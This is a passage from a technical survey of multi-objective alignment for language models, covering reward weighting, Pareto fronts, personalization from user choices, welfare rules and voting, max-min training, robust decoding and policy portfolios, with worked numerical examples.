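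How weights are sampled may also matter. MAESTRO uses 64 separately drawn weightings in each update, so the policy can learn directly how they differ. LambdaMix uses one weighting per update. If the prompt-conditioned baseline also used one per update, which the paper does not specify, successive updates would have pulled its single adapter in different directions.

Reward scaling is a less likely cause, because LambdaMix and the prompt-conditioned baseline both used standardized rewards. The starting model seems to have some effect. On Qwen3.6-27B, prompt conditioning varied harmlessness by 1.21, three times as much as on Qwen3.5-9B and not far below LambdaMix's 1.68. Larger models may be better at following numerical weights, although helpfulness varied by only 0.42.

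Neither team tested the other's method. Karouzos and Aletras built a prompt-conditioned baseline without MAESTRO's adversary, and list one default learning rate for all their online training. Lee and colleagues built their own version of Panacea, the closest method to LambdaMix in their comparison, and tried three learning rates. Panacea did badly in both papers, yet it had clearly beaten rewarded soups in its developers' own experiments. Researchers tend to know best how to tune their own method, so these results are better evidence for the winning methods than against the losing ones.

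### When one reward falls as the total rises

A front's position also depends on when training stops. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied cross-objective interference, in which some rewards improve while another gets worse. They trained three small models to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly, using nine existing ways of combining the rewards and one of their own. They counted a run as showing interference if a reward fell from its peak by more than a noise threshold and 15% of its range while another reward improved.

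Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. Eighteen of those runs used one of two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum caused interference. The same comparison can therefore produce different rankings on two models of almost the same size.

Lu and Jiang also derived a condition for when a reward will rise. Suppose a small training step of size η makes responses with a high combined score s more likely. The expected value of reward i then changes by approximately

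η · (average over prompts of Cov(r_i, s))

The covariance is measured over the policy's own responses. It is positive if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on reward i. For a weighted sum,

Cov(r_i, s) = w₁Cov(r_i, r₁) + … + w_N Cov(r_i, r_N)

In the medication example, the full answer scores (1, 0), the refusal (0, 1) and the partial answer (0.4, 0.4). If the policy gives each a third of the time, each reward has a variance of 0.169 and their covariance is −0.164. Helpfulness therefore rises only if 0.169w₁ is greater than 0.164w₂, which requires w₁ to be above 0.493. With weights of (0.49, 0.51), helpfulness falls from the first step.

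In that example, the fall is optimal under the chosen weights, since a refusal has the highest weighted sum. It is harder to tell whether the falls in Lu and Jiang's experiments were failures or ordinary trade-offs. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone, its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they used all three rewards. Accuracy also fell less from its peak (0.059 against 0.141). This shows that the other rewards caused most of the drop, but a policy moving along its Pareto front towards shorter, less accurate answers would produce the same result.

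Their remedy, COVER, raises a reward's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By the end of training, accuracy had 74% of the total weight. With equal weights, the loss in conciseness slightly outweighs the gain in accuracy, ignoring the clarity reward. COVER seems to have moved the policy to a different trade-off more than it improved the front.

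The covariance condition also fails to predict some declines. When the same researchers trained a model to follow instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended slightly lower than it started. But on the maths problems, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.36 although its covariance was almost never negative. The condition describes a single small step, and the combined effect of hundreds of steps can be quite different.

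### Noise and small experiments

Some published differences are too small to mean much. In Karouzos and Aletras's rewriting test, prompt conditioning on Qwen3.5-9B changed the share of rewrites that passed the privacy check by 0.009, which is one comment out of 111. They also don't report how much results vary between training seeds.

Lee and colleagues ran MAESTRO with five seeds. Its hypervolume on Reddit summaries had a standard deviation of 0.111, far larger than its 0.008 lead over Bone Soup, so the two are effectively tied. MAESTRO's lead on BeaverTails is much larger than the variation between seeds.

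Noise also tends to inflate hypervolume. If a policy ignores the reward weights it is given and a researcher measures it eleven times, the measurements will scatter around its true scores. The luckiest ones will form a small front, and the dominated ones will not reduce the hypervolume.

Using people as judges would avoid relying on reward models, but it takes many votes to separate similar policies. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) proved in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to identify a Pareto front reliably. The bound grows in proportion to the number of criteria and roughly in proportion to the number of models, and it quadruples when the gap between models halves. For eleven policies and two criteria, the worst-case bound for 95% reliability is about 1,200 votes if the better policy wins 55% of votes, and about 4,800 if it wins 52.5%.

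Sometimes there is hardly any front to measure, because the rewards barely conflict and one policy can do well on both. Even a perfect method will then have a narrow score range. For example, the two reward models that Lee and colleagues used for summaries agreed on 44% of pairs of responses, which is much closer to chance than the agreement between the reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training a separate policy for each end of the front is a good way to find out how much range is available.

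Most of this evidence comes from experiments with two rewards, although Lee and colleagues used up to three, with 13 weightings. The largest model in the two papers on prompt conditioning has 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. Interference depended strongly on the model even among small ones, so the rankings may well change in those larger models.

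## Finding the point that suits one user

For rewarded soups, Rame and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the mixing coefficients λ for a particular user. If the user can state reward weights w, the developer sets λ equal to w. Otherwise, the developer draws many values of λ at random, runs each mixture on validation prompts, and keeps the mixture whose responses the user rates highest.

In the captioning test with BLEU1 and ROUGE, setting λ equal to w came close to the best choice, and so did trying many values of λ. But the users in this test were formulas, each a weighted sum of the same two metrics that the experts had trained on, with known weights. A formula can also score thousands of captions consistently, while a person may tire or give contradictory answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about people, who may not know their weights or may not have any.

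Trying mixtures on a real person takes a lot of their time. With two rewards and coefficients in steps of 0.1, there are 11 mixtures, so a user who judges 20 responses from each must judge 220. With three rewards, there are 66 mixtures and 1,320 responses. The advantage is that the user's preferences can take any form. When Rame and colleagues scored captions with metrics that are not weighted sums of BLEU1 and ROUGE, mixtures still tended to do better than the models trained on either metric alone.

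### Why stated weights mislead

Setting λ equal to w is only a first guess even when w is right, because the rewards may differ in curvature. A more basic problem is that w is meaningful only relative to the units of the reward models. Suppose a developer replaces the harmlessness model with one that ranks responses identically but gives scores twice as large. The table shows the effect on three of the policies from the first section.

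| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equally weighted sum | Same, with harmlessness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.700 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.565 | 0.805 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.535 | 0.795 |

A user who asks for equal weights gets A with the old model and B with the new one. To keep the old trade-off, they would have to ask for weights of (2/3, 1/3).

Training reward models on comparisons does not give them common units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap reflects how many people agree on the better response. If labellers agree more about harmlessness than about helpfulness, the harmlessness gaps will be larger, and harmlessness will count for more at equal weights. But labellers' agreement about a criterion does not measure how much a particular user cares about it.

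People may also mean something other than an exchange rate when they give a weight, as in the earlier example from Kim and colleagues. Under weights of (0.75, 0.25), one point of helpfulness is worth three points of harmlessness. With the original units in the table, these weights select A, the least harmless policy. A user who calls helpfulness three times as important may mean only that it should usually come first, and might prefer B after seeing both policies. Kim and colleagues suggest offering presets to people who cannot state their weights.

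### Learning the weights from choices

It is easier to say which of two responses is better than to put a number on helpfulness. A developer can show the user pairs of responses and look for the weights that best explain the choices. The usual model is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum as the reward:

probability of preferring response 1 = σ(w·(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' lists of scores, and σ is the same function as in DPO. Suppose there are two rewards, and a user makes three choices. The gaps in the table are response 1's scores minus response 2's, and w₁ is the weight on helpfulness.

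| Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | w·(r₁ − r₂) | Choice | Range of w₁ left if choices contain no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 4w₁ − 2 | Response 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | −3 | 4w₁ − 3 | Response 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | −5 | 8w₁ − 5 | Response 1 | 0.625 to 0.75 |

If the user always picks the response with the higher weighted sum, each answer halves the range of possible w₁, so three answers narrow it to an eighth. The logistic model allows for mistakes, so the estimate narrows more slowly. Under this model, the combined probability of these three choices is 10% if w₁ is 0.5, 24% if it is 0.7 and 23% if it is 1. The best fit is a w₁ of about 0.82, which gives a probability of 28%. Three answers therefore make low values of w₁ unlikely but leave a wide range plausible.

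The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. If response 1 scores 1 point higher than response 2 on both rewards, the model predicts a 73% chance that the user will choose it whatever the weights, so the user's choice gives no information about w.

Learning the weights from a user's choices also handles reward models that score on different scales. If one reward model's scores double, the best-fitting weight on that reward halves and the predictions stay the same, as long as the weights need not sum to one. The total size of the weights then reflects how consistently the user chooses.

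### Shared reward directions

A user may care about something that none of the reward models measures. Training a new reward model for each person would take too many comparisons, and pooling everyone's comparisons loses the differences between people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the problem with pooling using one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A reward model trained on both users' comparisons gives the two styles about the same score, which suits neither user.

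A compromise is to learn a few reward models from many people's choices and describe each person by their weights on them. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) start with a table of choices that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They then look for a small set of base rewards and a list of weights for each user that together predict the entries. They write these weights as λ, but the weights correspond to w because they apply to rewards. Many solutions predict equally well, since doubling every base reward and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. To stabilize training, they start from a standard matrix factorization of the table and penalize large weights.

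The base rewards have no names at first, but GPT-4 generated possible labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", from the responses that scored highest and lowest on each. For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and only their weights are learned. With 40 answers per user, using more than six base rewards brought little improvement.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use the same idea but require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. They tested how often the fitted rewards predicted new users' choices between responses that those users had not yet compared. The table compares their accuracy with that of a single reward model for everyone, and gives a range where the setting varied.

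| Data | Choices per new user | One shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3.9 on average | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0–64.3% | 66.2–66.7% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 9 | 86.4–93.1% | 93.3–96.1% |

PRISM is the most relevant test, because it contains conversations with real people from 75 countries. A gain of ten percentage points from about four choices is large, though the model still gets 29% of choices wrong. On Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when the training data included 150 choices per existing user instead of 100. The simulated users are an easy case, because Bose and colleagues built their preferences from random weights on ten reward models, which fits LoRe's assumptions exactly.

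Predicting choices is also easier than writing a response that someone likes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether they could write such responses with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The base rewards came from simulated users, so better data might raise this figure. But everybody may have liked some of the changes, which the study could have tested by showing volunteers answers adapted to someone else's weights.

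Shenfeld and colleagues also compared learned weights with instructions that PRISM participants had written for the model. Answers that followed the written instructions beat unpersonalized answers 62% of the time. Answers based on learned weights did so 77% of the time after five choices and 80% after ten. This supports learning from people's choices over asking them to describe what they want, but a language model playing the participants judged the answers.

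### Asking informative questions

Five to fifteen questions are enough only if they are well chosen. Shenfeld and colleagues track which combination of weights the user's answers have left most uncertain, then generate two responses that differ mainly in that combination. Answers to 15 questions chosen this way predicted preferences as well as answers to more than 40 random ones. In tests with simulated users, personalized responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20.

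Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, apply the idea to a single request. Their method, UserAlign, generates a fixed pool of 20 text responses or 40 images and looks for the user's favourite. In place of reward scores, it uses numerical descriptions of each response from a general-purpose embedding model, with one weight per number. Each round has four steps:

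1. Estimate the weights from the choices so far, and take the response with the highest weighted sum as the current favourite.
2. Among the weights that are still possible, find the response that could beat the favourite by the most.
3. If that lead is below a chosen threshold, stop and return the favourite.
4. Otherwise, ask the user to choose between the two, and rule out all weights that contradict the answer.

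The last step assumes that every choice is error-free, as does the final column of the earlier table. A version that allowed for errors needed many more questions.

Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 people online. Half played a character described to them, and the other half followed their own tastes. The table shows the share of the second group who preferred the selected response to the model's default response.

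| Task | Questions | UserAlign | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food suggestions | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

Choosing the questions carefully helped with food, but the differences for images are within the margin of error. Among people playing a character, UserAlign had a clearer lead on images after 20 questions (90.0% against 81.5%), perhaps because people answer more consistently from a short description than from their own taste. A session took about seven and a half minutes, which is long for one dinner suggestion. UserAlign also starts over with each request, whereas weights on shared reward directions carry over to later requests.

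### Weights from the prompt or from examples

Other methods don't require asking the user anything. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict suitable weights from the prompt. To make the training targets, they score the preferred response in each recorded comparison with every reward model, then convert the scores into weights with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the results.

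These targets depend heavily on the reward models' units. If the preferred response scores 3 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, a softmax with temperature 1 gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 2 to every harmlessness score makes the weights equal, even though it doesn't change how any two responses compare. The targets also ignore the rejected response. If both responses were equally helpful, helpfulness can't explain the choice, even if the preferred response scored high on it.

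The method still improved results. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, a model trained with predicted weights won 63.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, while one trained with equal weights won 44.2%. Equal weighting is a weak baseline, however, because the same model with only supervised fine-tuning won 48.5%. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating the weight-predicting network while the policy trains. The updates partly favour weights that make the policy's own high-scoring responses more likely.

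Both networks take only the prompt as input, so two people who ask the same question get the same weights. Choosing weights by prompt may be a sensible default, since a medical question probably needs more caution than a request for a joke, but it does not adapt to the user. *MATO* starts from the user's weights and adjusts them as the model writes, raising the weight on any reward that has fallen behind. A setting controls how far the weights can move. Someone who deliberately gave harmlessness a low weight might not want it raised.

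A reward model can also infer the preference from examples. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026), the reward model takes a list of earlier choices as input when it scores a new pair. It outputs the probability that the first response is better and a measure of confidence, without ever calculating w. Training penalizes strong conclusions, especially when there are few examples.

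The model ranked 60.5% of pairs correctly on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, when given one example, and 70.8% when given 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with no examples, so the model's advantage is more in control than in accuracy. When Hong and colleagues mixed examples that favoured answering with examples that favoured refusing, the model's judgements shifted smoothly with the mixture. In a test on moral dilemmas, they reversed the preferences in a varying share of 64 examples. The model then followed the reversed preference on a share of new pairs that differed from the share of reversed examples by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

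The model also followed examples that favoured harmful or dishonest responses, matching their preferences on up to 89% of new pairs. A provider that lets users supply examples would need separate limits on what the resulting policy can do.

### Errors, thresholds and consent

Methods that need few questions are sensitive to mistaken answers. If a user's true w₁ is 0.7 in the three-choice example, the logistic model gives a 45% chance that this user picks response 1 from the second pair. Treating that answer as error-free would permanently rule out every w₁ up to 0.75, including the true value. With the logistic model, later answers could still correct the estimate. Informative questions are often close calls like this one, where mistakes are most likely. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences within a short session on one task. This is less plausible for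 weights that a provider stores for months, and Kim and colleagues warn that preferences may shift over time.

Some consistent preferences don't fit any set of weights. Suppose a user requires a harmlessness score of at least 0.5 and, above that, cares only about helpfulness. Given responses with (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of (0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6), they choose the second, which implies that the weight on helpfulness, w₁, is below 0.33. Given (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.9), they choose the first, which implies that w₁ is above 0.43. A logistic fit would treat this conflict as noise and produce a compromise that might break the user's rule. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums cannot express every preference. A developer could add a reward for passing the threshold, or let the user judge finished policies directly.

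When a system infers users' weights without asking, they may not know it has done so. Pădurean and colleagues call for transparency about how systems collect and use preferences. If the rewards have names, a provider can show users their inferred weights and let them make changes. This is harder with learned reward directions, whose labels are generated by another model and may be wrong, and harder still when the system stores a user's preferences only as a list of past choices.

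## Choosing one policy or a short menu for many people

A provider that gives everyone the same policy has to choose for people who disagree. The Pareto front narrows the choice by removing dominated policies. But Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, point out that the front gives no guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs among the rest. A provider can apply a rule for comparing one group's gains with another's losses, or hold a vote. It can also offer a few policies and let people pick.

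### Sum, product and minimum

Suppose the two rewards in the running example measure how satisfied two groups are, and the provider has to adopt A, B or C.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.13 | 0.312 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.286 | 0.52 |

The sum (utilitarian welfare) selects A, the product (Nash welfare) selects B, and the minimum (egalitarian welfare) selects C.

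The sum counts a gain of 0.1 the same whoever receives it. Someone with an even chance of belonging to either group would expect the highest score from A, but A gives group 2 only about half of what B does. The minimum protects the worse-off group but ignores losses to everyone else. Moving from B to C gives group 2 an extra 0.04, and the minimum would favor this move for any loss to group 1 of less than 0.17. The product compares proportional changes. Moving from B to A raises group 1's score by 38% and lowers group 2's by 48%, while moving from B to C lowers group 1's by 15% and raises group 2's by 8%. Both moves reduce the product, so it favors B.

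Doubling the second reward's scores switches the sum's choice from A to B, as it did with a single user's equal weights. The minimum also switches to B, because the minimums for A, B and C become 0.50, 0.65 and 0.55. Every policy's product doubles, so the product still selects B. But the product's choice depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to all of group 2's scores changes the products to 1.125, 0.962 and 0.836, so A wins. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so a developer who uses the product has to choose one, such as the starting model's score.

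All three rules belong to one family, the p-means. For N positive scores x₁ to x_N, the p-mean is

((x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them the same way as the product, and as p goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. Lower values of p give more priority to people who are worse off. In the example, A is best for p above about 0.89, C is best below about −4.2, and B is best in between.

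Kim and colleagues cite a result that only p-means satisfy several standard axioms together, including symmetry and independence of scale. Under symmetry, swapping two people's scores changes nothing. Independence of scale here means that multiplying everyone's scores by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Of these means, only the geometric mean also keeps the same ranking when a single group's scale changes.

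Treating groups equally is different from treating people equally. If each person counts equally, maximizing the product also selects A once group 1 contains more than about two thirds of the population. Maximizing the minimum selects C regardless of the groups' sizes.

### Voting along the front

Voting requires no comparison between one person's scores and another's. Suppose everyone judges policies by the same two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, and people differ only in how they weight them. If the front is concave, each further gain in helpfulness requires giving up more harmlessness than the last. A person's weighted sum of the two therefore rises along the front to a single peak and then falls.

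The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when all voters have single-peaked preferences, the median option beats every other option in a simple majority vote, as Vlek explains in *Duncan Black*. Here the median option is the favourite of the person with the median weight. The table shows how five people would vote.

| Weight on helpfulness | Favourite | A against B | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
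| 0.10 | C | B | C |
| 0.20 | C | B | C |
| 0.40 | B | B | B |
| 0.90 | A | A | B |
| 0.95 | A | A | B |

B wins both votes by three to two, although only one person ranks it first. Adding up the five people's weighted sums would select A instead, because the total is highest for the policy that is best at their average weight, 0.51. The average is also easier to manipulate than the median. If the fourth person claimed a weight of 1, the average would rise but the median would stay at 0.40.

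With two criteria, the argument works even if the front has a dent. For any two policies, the people who prefer the more helpful one are those whose weight on helpfulness is above some threshold, so the one the median person prefers gets at least half of the votes.

The result is much less attractive when each reward belongs to one group. Everyone in group 1 then votes for A and everyone in group 2 votes for C. If the groups have 51 and 49 members, the larger group gets its preferred end of the front, however much the smaller group loses.

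With three or more criteria, there may be no majority winner. Suppose three people each care about only one criterion and have to choose between policies X, Y and Z.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Y beats X by two votes to one, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. If the group votes between two of the policies and then between the winner and the third, the third wins, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome.

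Such cycles are common in theory. Richard McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), and more generally in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), that when options vary in several dimensions, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. He adds that the series can even end at a Pareto-dominated option. A provider can prevent that by putting only Pareto-optimal policies on the ballot, but the cycle above would remain.

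Other results are more reassuring. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, argue that it is much easier to move votes towards the centre than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite. The conditions roughly rule out populations that split into separate clusters, such as the three people above, two thirds of whom would vote to replace any of the three policies. Where they hold, a provider could adopt the policy for people's average weights and require a 64% majority to replace it.

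### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also build a welfare rule into training, so that they get one policy without first producing a front. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this with the minimum:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that best explains their recorded choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.
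3. Train the policy. At each step, find the group with the lowest expected reward and make a PPO update, with a KL penalty, for that group alone.

The method addresses a problem with training one reward model on everyone's preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that such a model serves a group worse when the group is small or its preferences are unusual. In their test with two groups of simulated users, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were the same size. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

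They then trained Tulu2-7B for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the starting model, first by the larger group's standards and then by the smaller group's.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
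| Single reward, ratio of 10 to 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The advantage over the last row is large, but the max-min reward models seem to have learned from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Most of the differences there are small for a test with 50 prompts. Max-min training also did slightly better for the first group in every pair, so these groups' preferences can't have conflicted much. The experiment doesn't show how much a majority would lose when preferences conflict more.

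*APPA* (2026) warns that training only for the worst-off group discards the other groups' rewards and may stall once that group improves. Its method gives every group some weight, gives more to groups that have scored poorly so far, and returns to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal. Its fairness index reached at least 0.999 out of 1 on one dataset. However, the index measures only equality, so a policy that served every group equally badly would also score 1.

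### Playing against the worst weighting

Max-min training, like Chebyshev scalarization, amounts to maximizing a weighted sum whose weights change. In max-min training, an opponent chooses the weights w to make the sum as low as possible. *MPO* (2025) uses this connection to relate max-min training to multi-objective RLHF.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, play this game while the model writes. Their method, RMOD, leaves the language model frozen and trains a value function for each reward, which predicts the final score from an unfinished response. It then writes in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens:

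1. Generate 16 candidate blocks from the frozen model.
2. Predict every reward for each candidate z, which gives a list of values V(z).
3. Find the worst-case weights, the w that minimizes

log Σ π_ref(z) · exp(w·V(z) / β)

4. Add the candidate with the highest w·V(z) to the response, and start again.

The formula in the third step comes from the optimum under a KL penalty. For fixed weights, the best value of the objective is β log Z, where Z is the normalizing factor, so an opponent who chooses the weights to make this value low must minimize log Z. This minimization is convex and has only one variable per reward, so it is quick to solve. A smaller β concentrates the weights on the reward with the lowest score, and a larger β makes them more even.

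The fourth step is a shortcut because RMOD picks the top candidate instead of sampling from the random policy that solves the game. In the medication example, with whole responses as blocks, the worst-case weights are equal by symmetry, and the random policy has an expected score of 0.477 on both rewards at β = 0.2. The top candidate is the full answer or the refusal, so RMOD can pass over the compromise even though it is meant to protect the worst reward.

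Son and colleagues tested RMOD with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's assistant data. A response won if the lower of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores exceeded the lower of the frozen model's two scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1% of the time, the same decoding with equal weights won 57.6%, and reinforcement learning with equal weights won 54.6%. On 1,024 prompts, the 1.5-point gap between the first two is about what chance would produce. With reward models as judges, RMOD led some of the other decoding methods by as much as 20%.

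The experiments also covered up to ten objectives, such as autonomy and compassion. RMOD's lowest reward was always higher than equal-weight decoding's, but both fell as the number of objectives grew. Finding the worst-case weights makes RMOD less than 5% slower than equal-weight decoding, but both take about ten times as long as ordinary generation because they generate and score 16 candidates. A model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses avoids this delay and won 57.9% of comparisons.

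With RMOD, nobody has to choose w, but someone still has to judge how the reward models' scales compare. Adding a constant to one model's scores can change which reward is lowest, and therefore which one RMOD prioritizes.

### A menu for every weighting

If each person can use a different policy, the provider doesn't have to pick a single winner. A portfolio is a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every w. Write J_w(π) for the weighted sum of a policy's expected rewards minus any KL penalty, and opt_w for its highest attainable value. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim and colleagues call a set of policies an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio if, for every w, at least one policy π in the set satisfies

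J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · opt_w − δ

In the running example, without a KL penalty, the best menu of two policies is A and C, even though B is a good compromise when everyone must share one policy. The person this menu serves worst has a weight of about 0.44 on helpfulness. They would get 0.554 from B but can get only 0.533 from the menu, so δ is 0.021. The largest loss is 0.04 with a menu of A and B, and 0.25 with a menu of B and C.

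Kim and colleagues' algorithm, PALM, builds such a menu in three stages.

PALM first lists the weightings that the menu has to cover. It sets one weight to 1 and lets each of the others be 0 or one of the values α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)² and so on up to 1. It then divides the weights by their total so that they sum to 1. Neighbouring weights therefore differ by a roughly constant ratio. In an evenly spaced grid, the same step that doubles a weight from 0.05 to 0.10 raises a weight of 0.50 by only 10%. With two rewards, μ = 0.4 and α = 0.2, PALM's grid has 13 weightings.

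**Lazy search.** Training a policy for every weighting on the grid would give a portfolio, but many of the runs would be unnecessary. For a fixed policy, J_w is linear in w. The best value, opt_w, is the maximum of these linear functions, so between any two weightings it can't rise above the straight line joining its values at those two weightings, which limits what a new training run could achieve. If an existing policy comes close enough to this limit, PALM skips the run. Otherwise, it next trains at the weighting where the shortfall could be largest.

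In the example, training at the two ends gives policy A, which scores 0.90 when only helpfulness counts, and policy C, which scores 0.52 when only harmlessness counts. At a weight of 0.44 on helpfulness, the limit is 0.685 and the better of these two policies scores 0.533, so the possible shortfall is 0.152. PALM therefore trains at that weight and finds policy B. After that, no possible shortfall exceeds 0.02, and the search can stop after three runs.

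Finally, PALM prunes redundant policies by repeatedly keeping the policy that covers the most weightings not yet covered. With a tolerance of 0.025, it could drop B and leave A and C.

### How long the menu has to be

With d rewards, Kim and colleagues prove that the menu never needs more than

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies, where log is the natural logarithm. In return, ε is at most 2μ and δ is at most 3dαR_max + 2μf_max. R_max is the largest total of the absolute expected rewards that any policy can have, and f_max is the largest KL penalty.

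With three rewards, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 232,000 policies. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and there is no KL penalty, the guarantee still allows a shortfall of 20% plus 0.27. The theorem shows that a finite menu is always enough and that the limit grows quickly with the number of rewards, but it is very little help in estimating how many policies a provider will need.

The experiments needed far fewer. They obtained the policy for each weighting by fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B for mathematics, training adapters on the same model for HelpSteer, and using multi-objective decoding for the other two tasks. The last two columns show, at the worst weighting tested, how far the best policy on the menu fell short of one made for the user's own weights. The comparison menu has the same number of policies but uses evenly spaced weights.

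| Task | Rewards | Grid | Policies tried | Menu | Worst shortfall, PALM | Worst shortfall, even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.00% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

Menus of three to six policies therefore covered nearly every weighting tested. But PALM tried more policies than it kept, while the evenly spaced menus included every policy tried. The comparison is fair for a provider concerned about the cost of running and checking policies, but less fair for one concerned about the cost of training them. When Kim and colleagues gave an evenly spaced grid the same search and pruning, its worst shortfall was also 0.04% on the safety task, and it was 0.7% on the assistant task. Much of the improvement seems to come from trying extra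 policies and discarding the redundant ones.

The worst case also comes from a sample of only 20 to 200 weightings, so the true worst case may be larger. The experiments used coarser settings than the theorem assumes, so the theorem does not guarantee the small shortfalls measured in them.

The menu can stay short even when there are many rewards. The reward model for HelpSteer scores 19 qualities, many of which are correlated. Kim and colleagues built the menu for four that overlap little, including coherence and safety. When they tested it on weightings of all 19, the shortfalls grew only moderately. The provider can also restrict PALM's grid to people who care about a few qualities at a time, but has to decide how many.

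### Menus over welfare rules

When each reward represents a different group, people may disagree about the welfare rule as well as the weights. In their 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues build a portfolio for this disagreement, with a nearly optimal policy for every p-mean from the minimum to the average. It guarantees at least a fraction α of the best attainable welfare for each p. (This α is unrelated to the one in PALM's grid.)

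The algorithm starts from p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of groups. At that value the p-mean is already so close to the minimum that one policy can cover every lower p. The algorithm then searches for the highest p at which this policy is still good enough, finds the best policy there, and continues until it reaches p = 1. If every reward lies between two positive limits with ratio κ, the number of policies is at most proportional to

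ln κ / ln(1/α)

This limit doesn't depend on the number of groups.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi with four routes, on aid to twelve groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and on phone calls from health workers to mothers in India. No portfolio had more than ten policies. For the health calls, one policy achieved at least 92% of the best welfare for every p tested, and two achieved 98%. For disaster aid, the figures were 71% with one policy, 90% with two and 99.8% with four.

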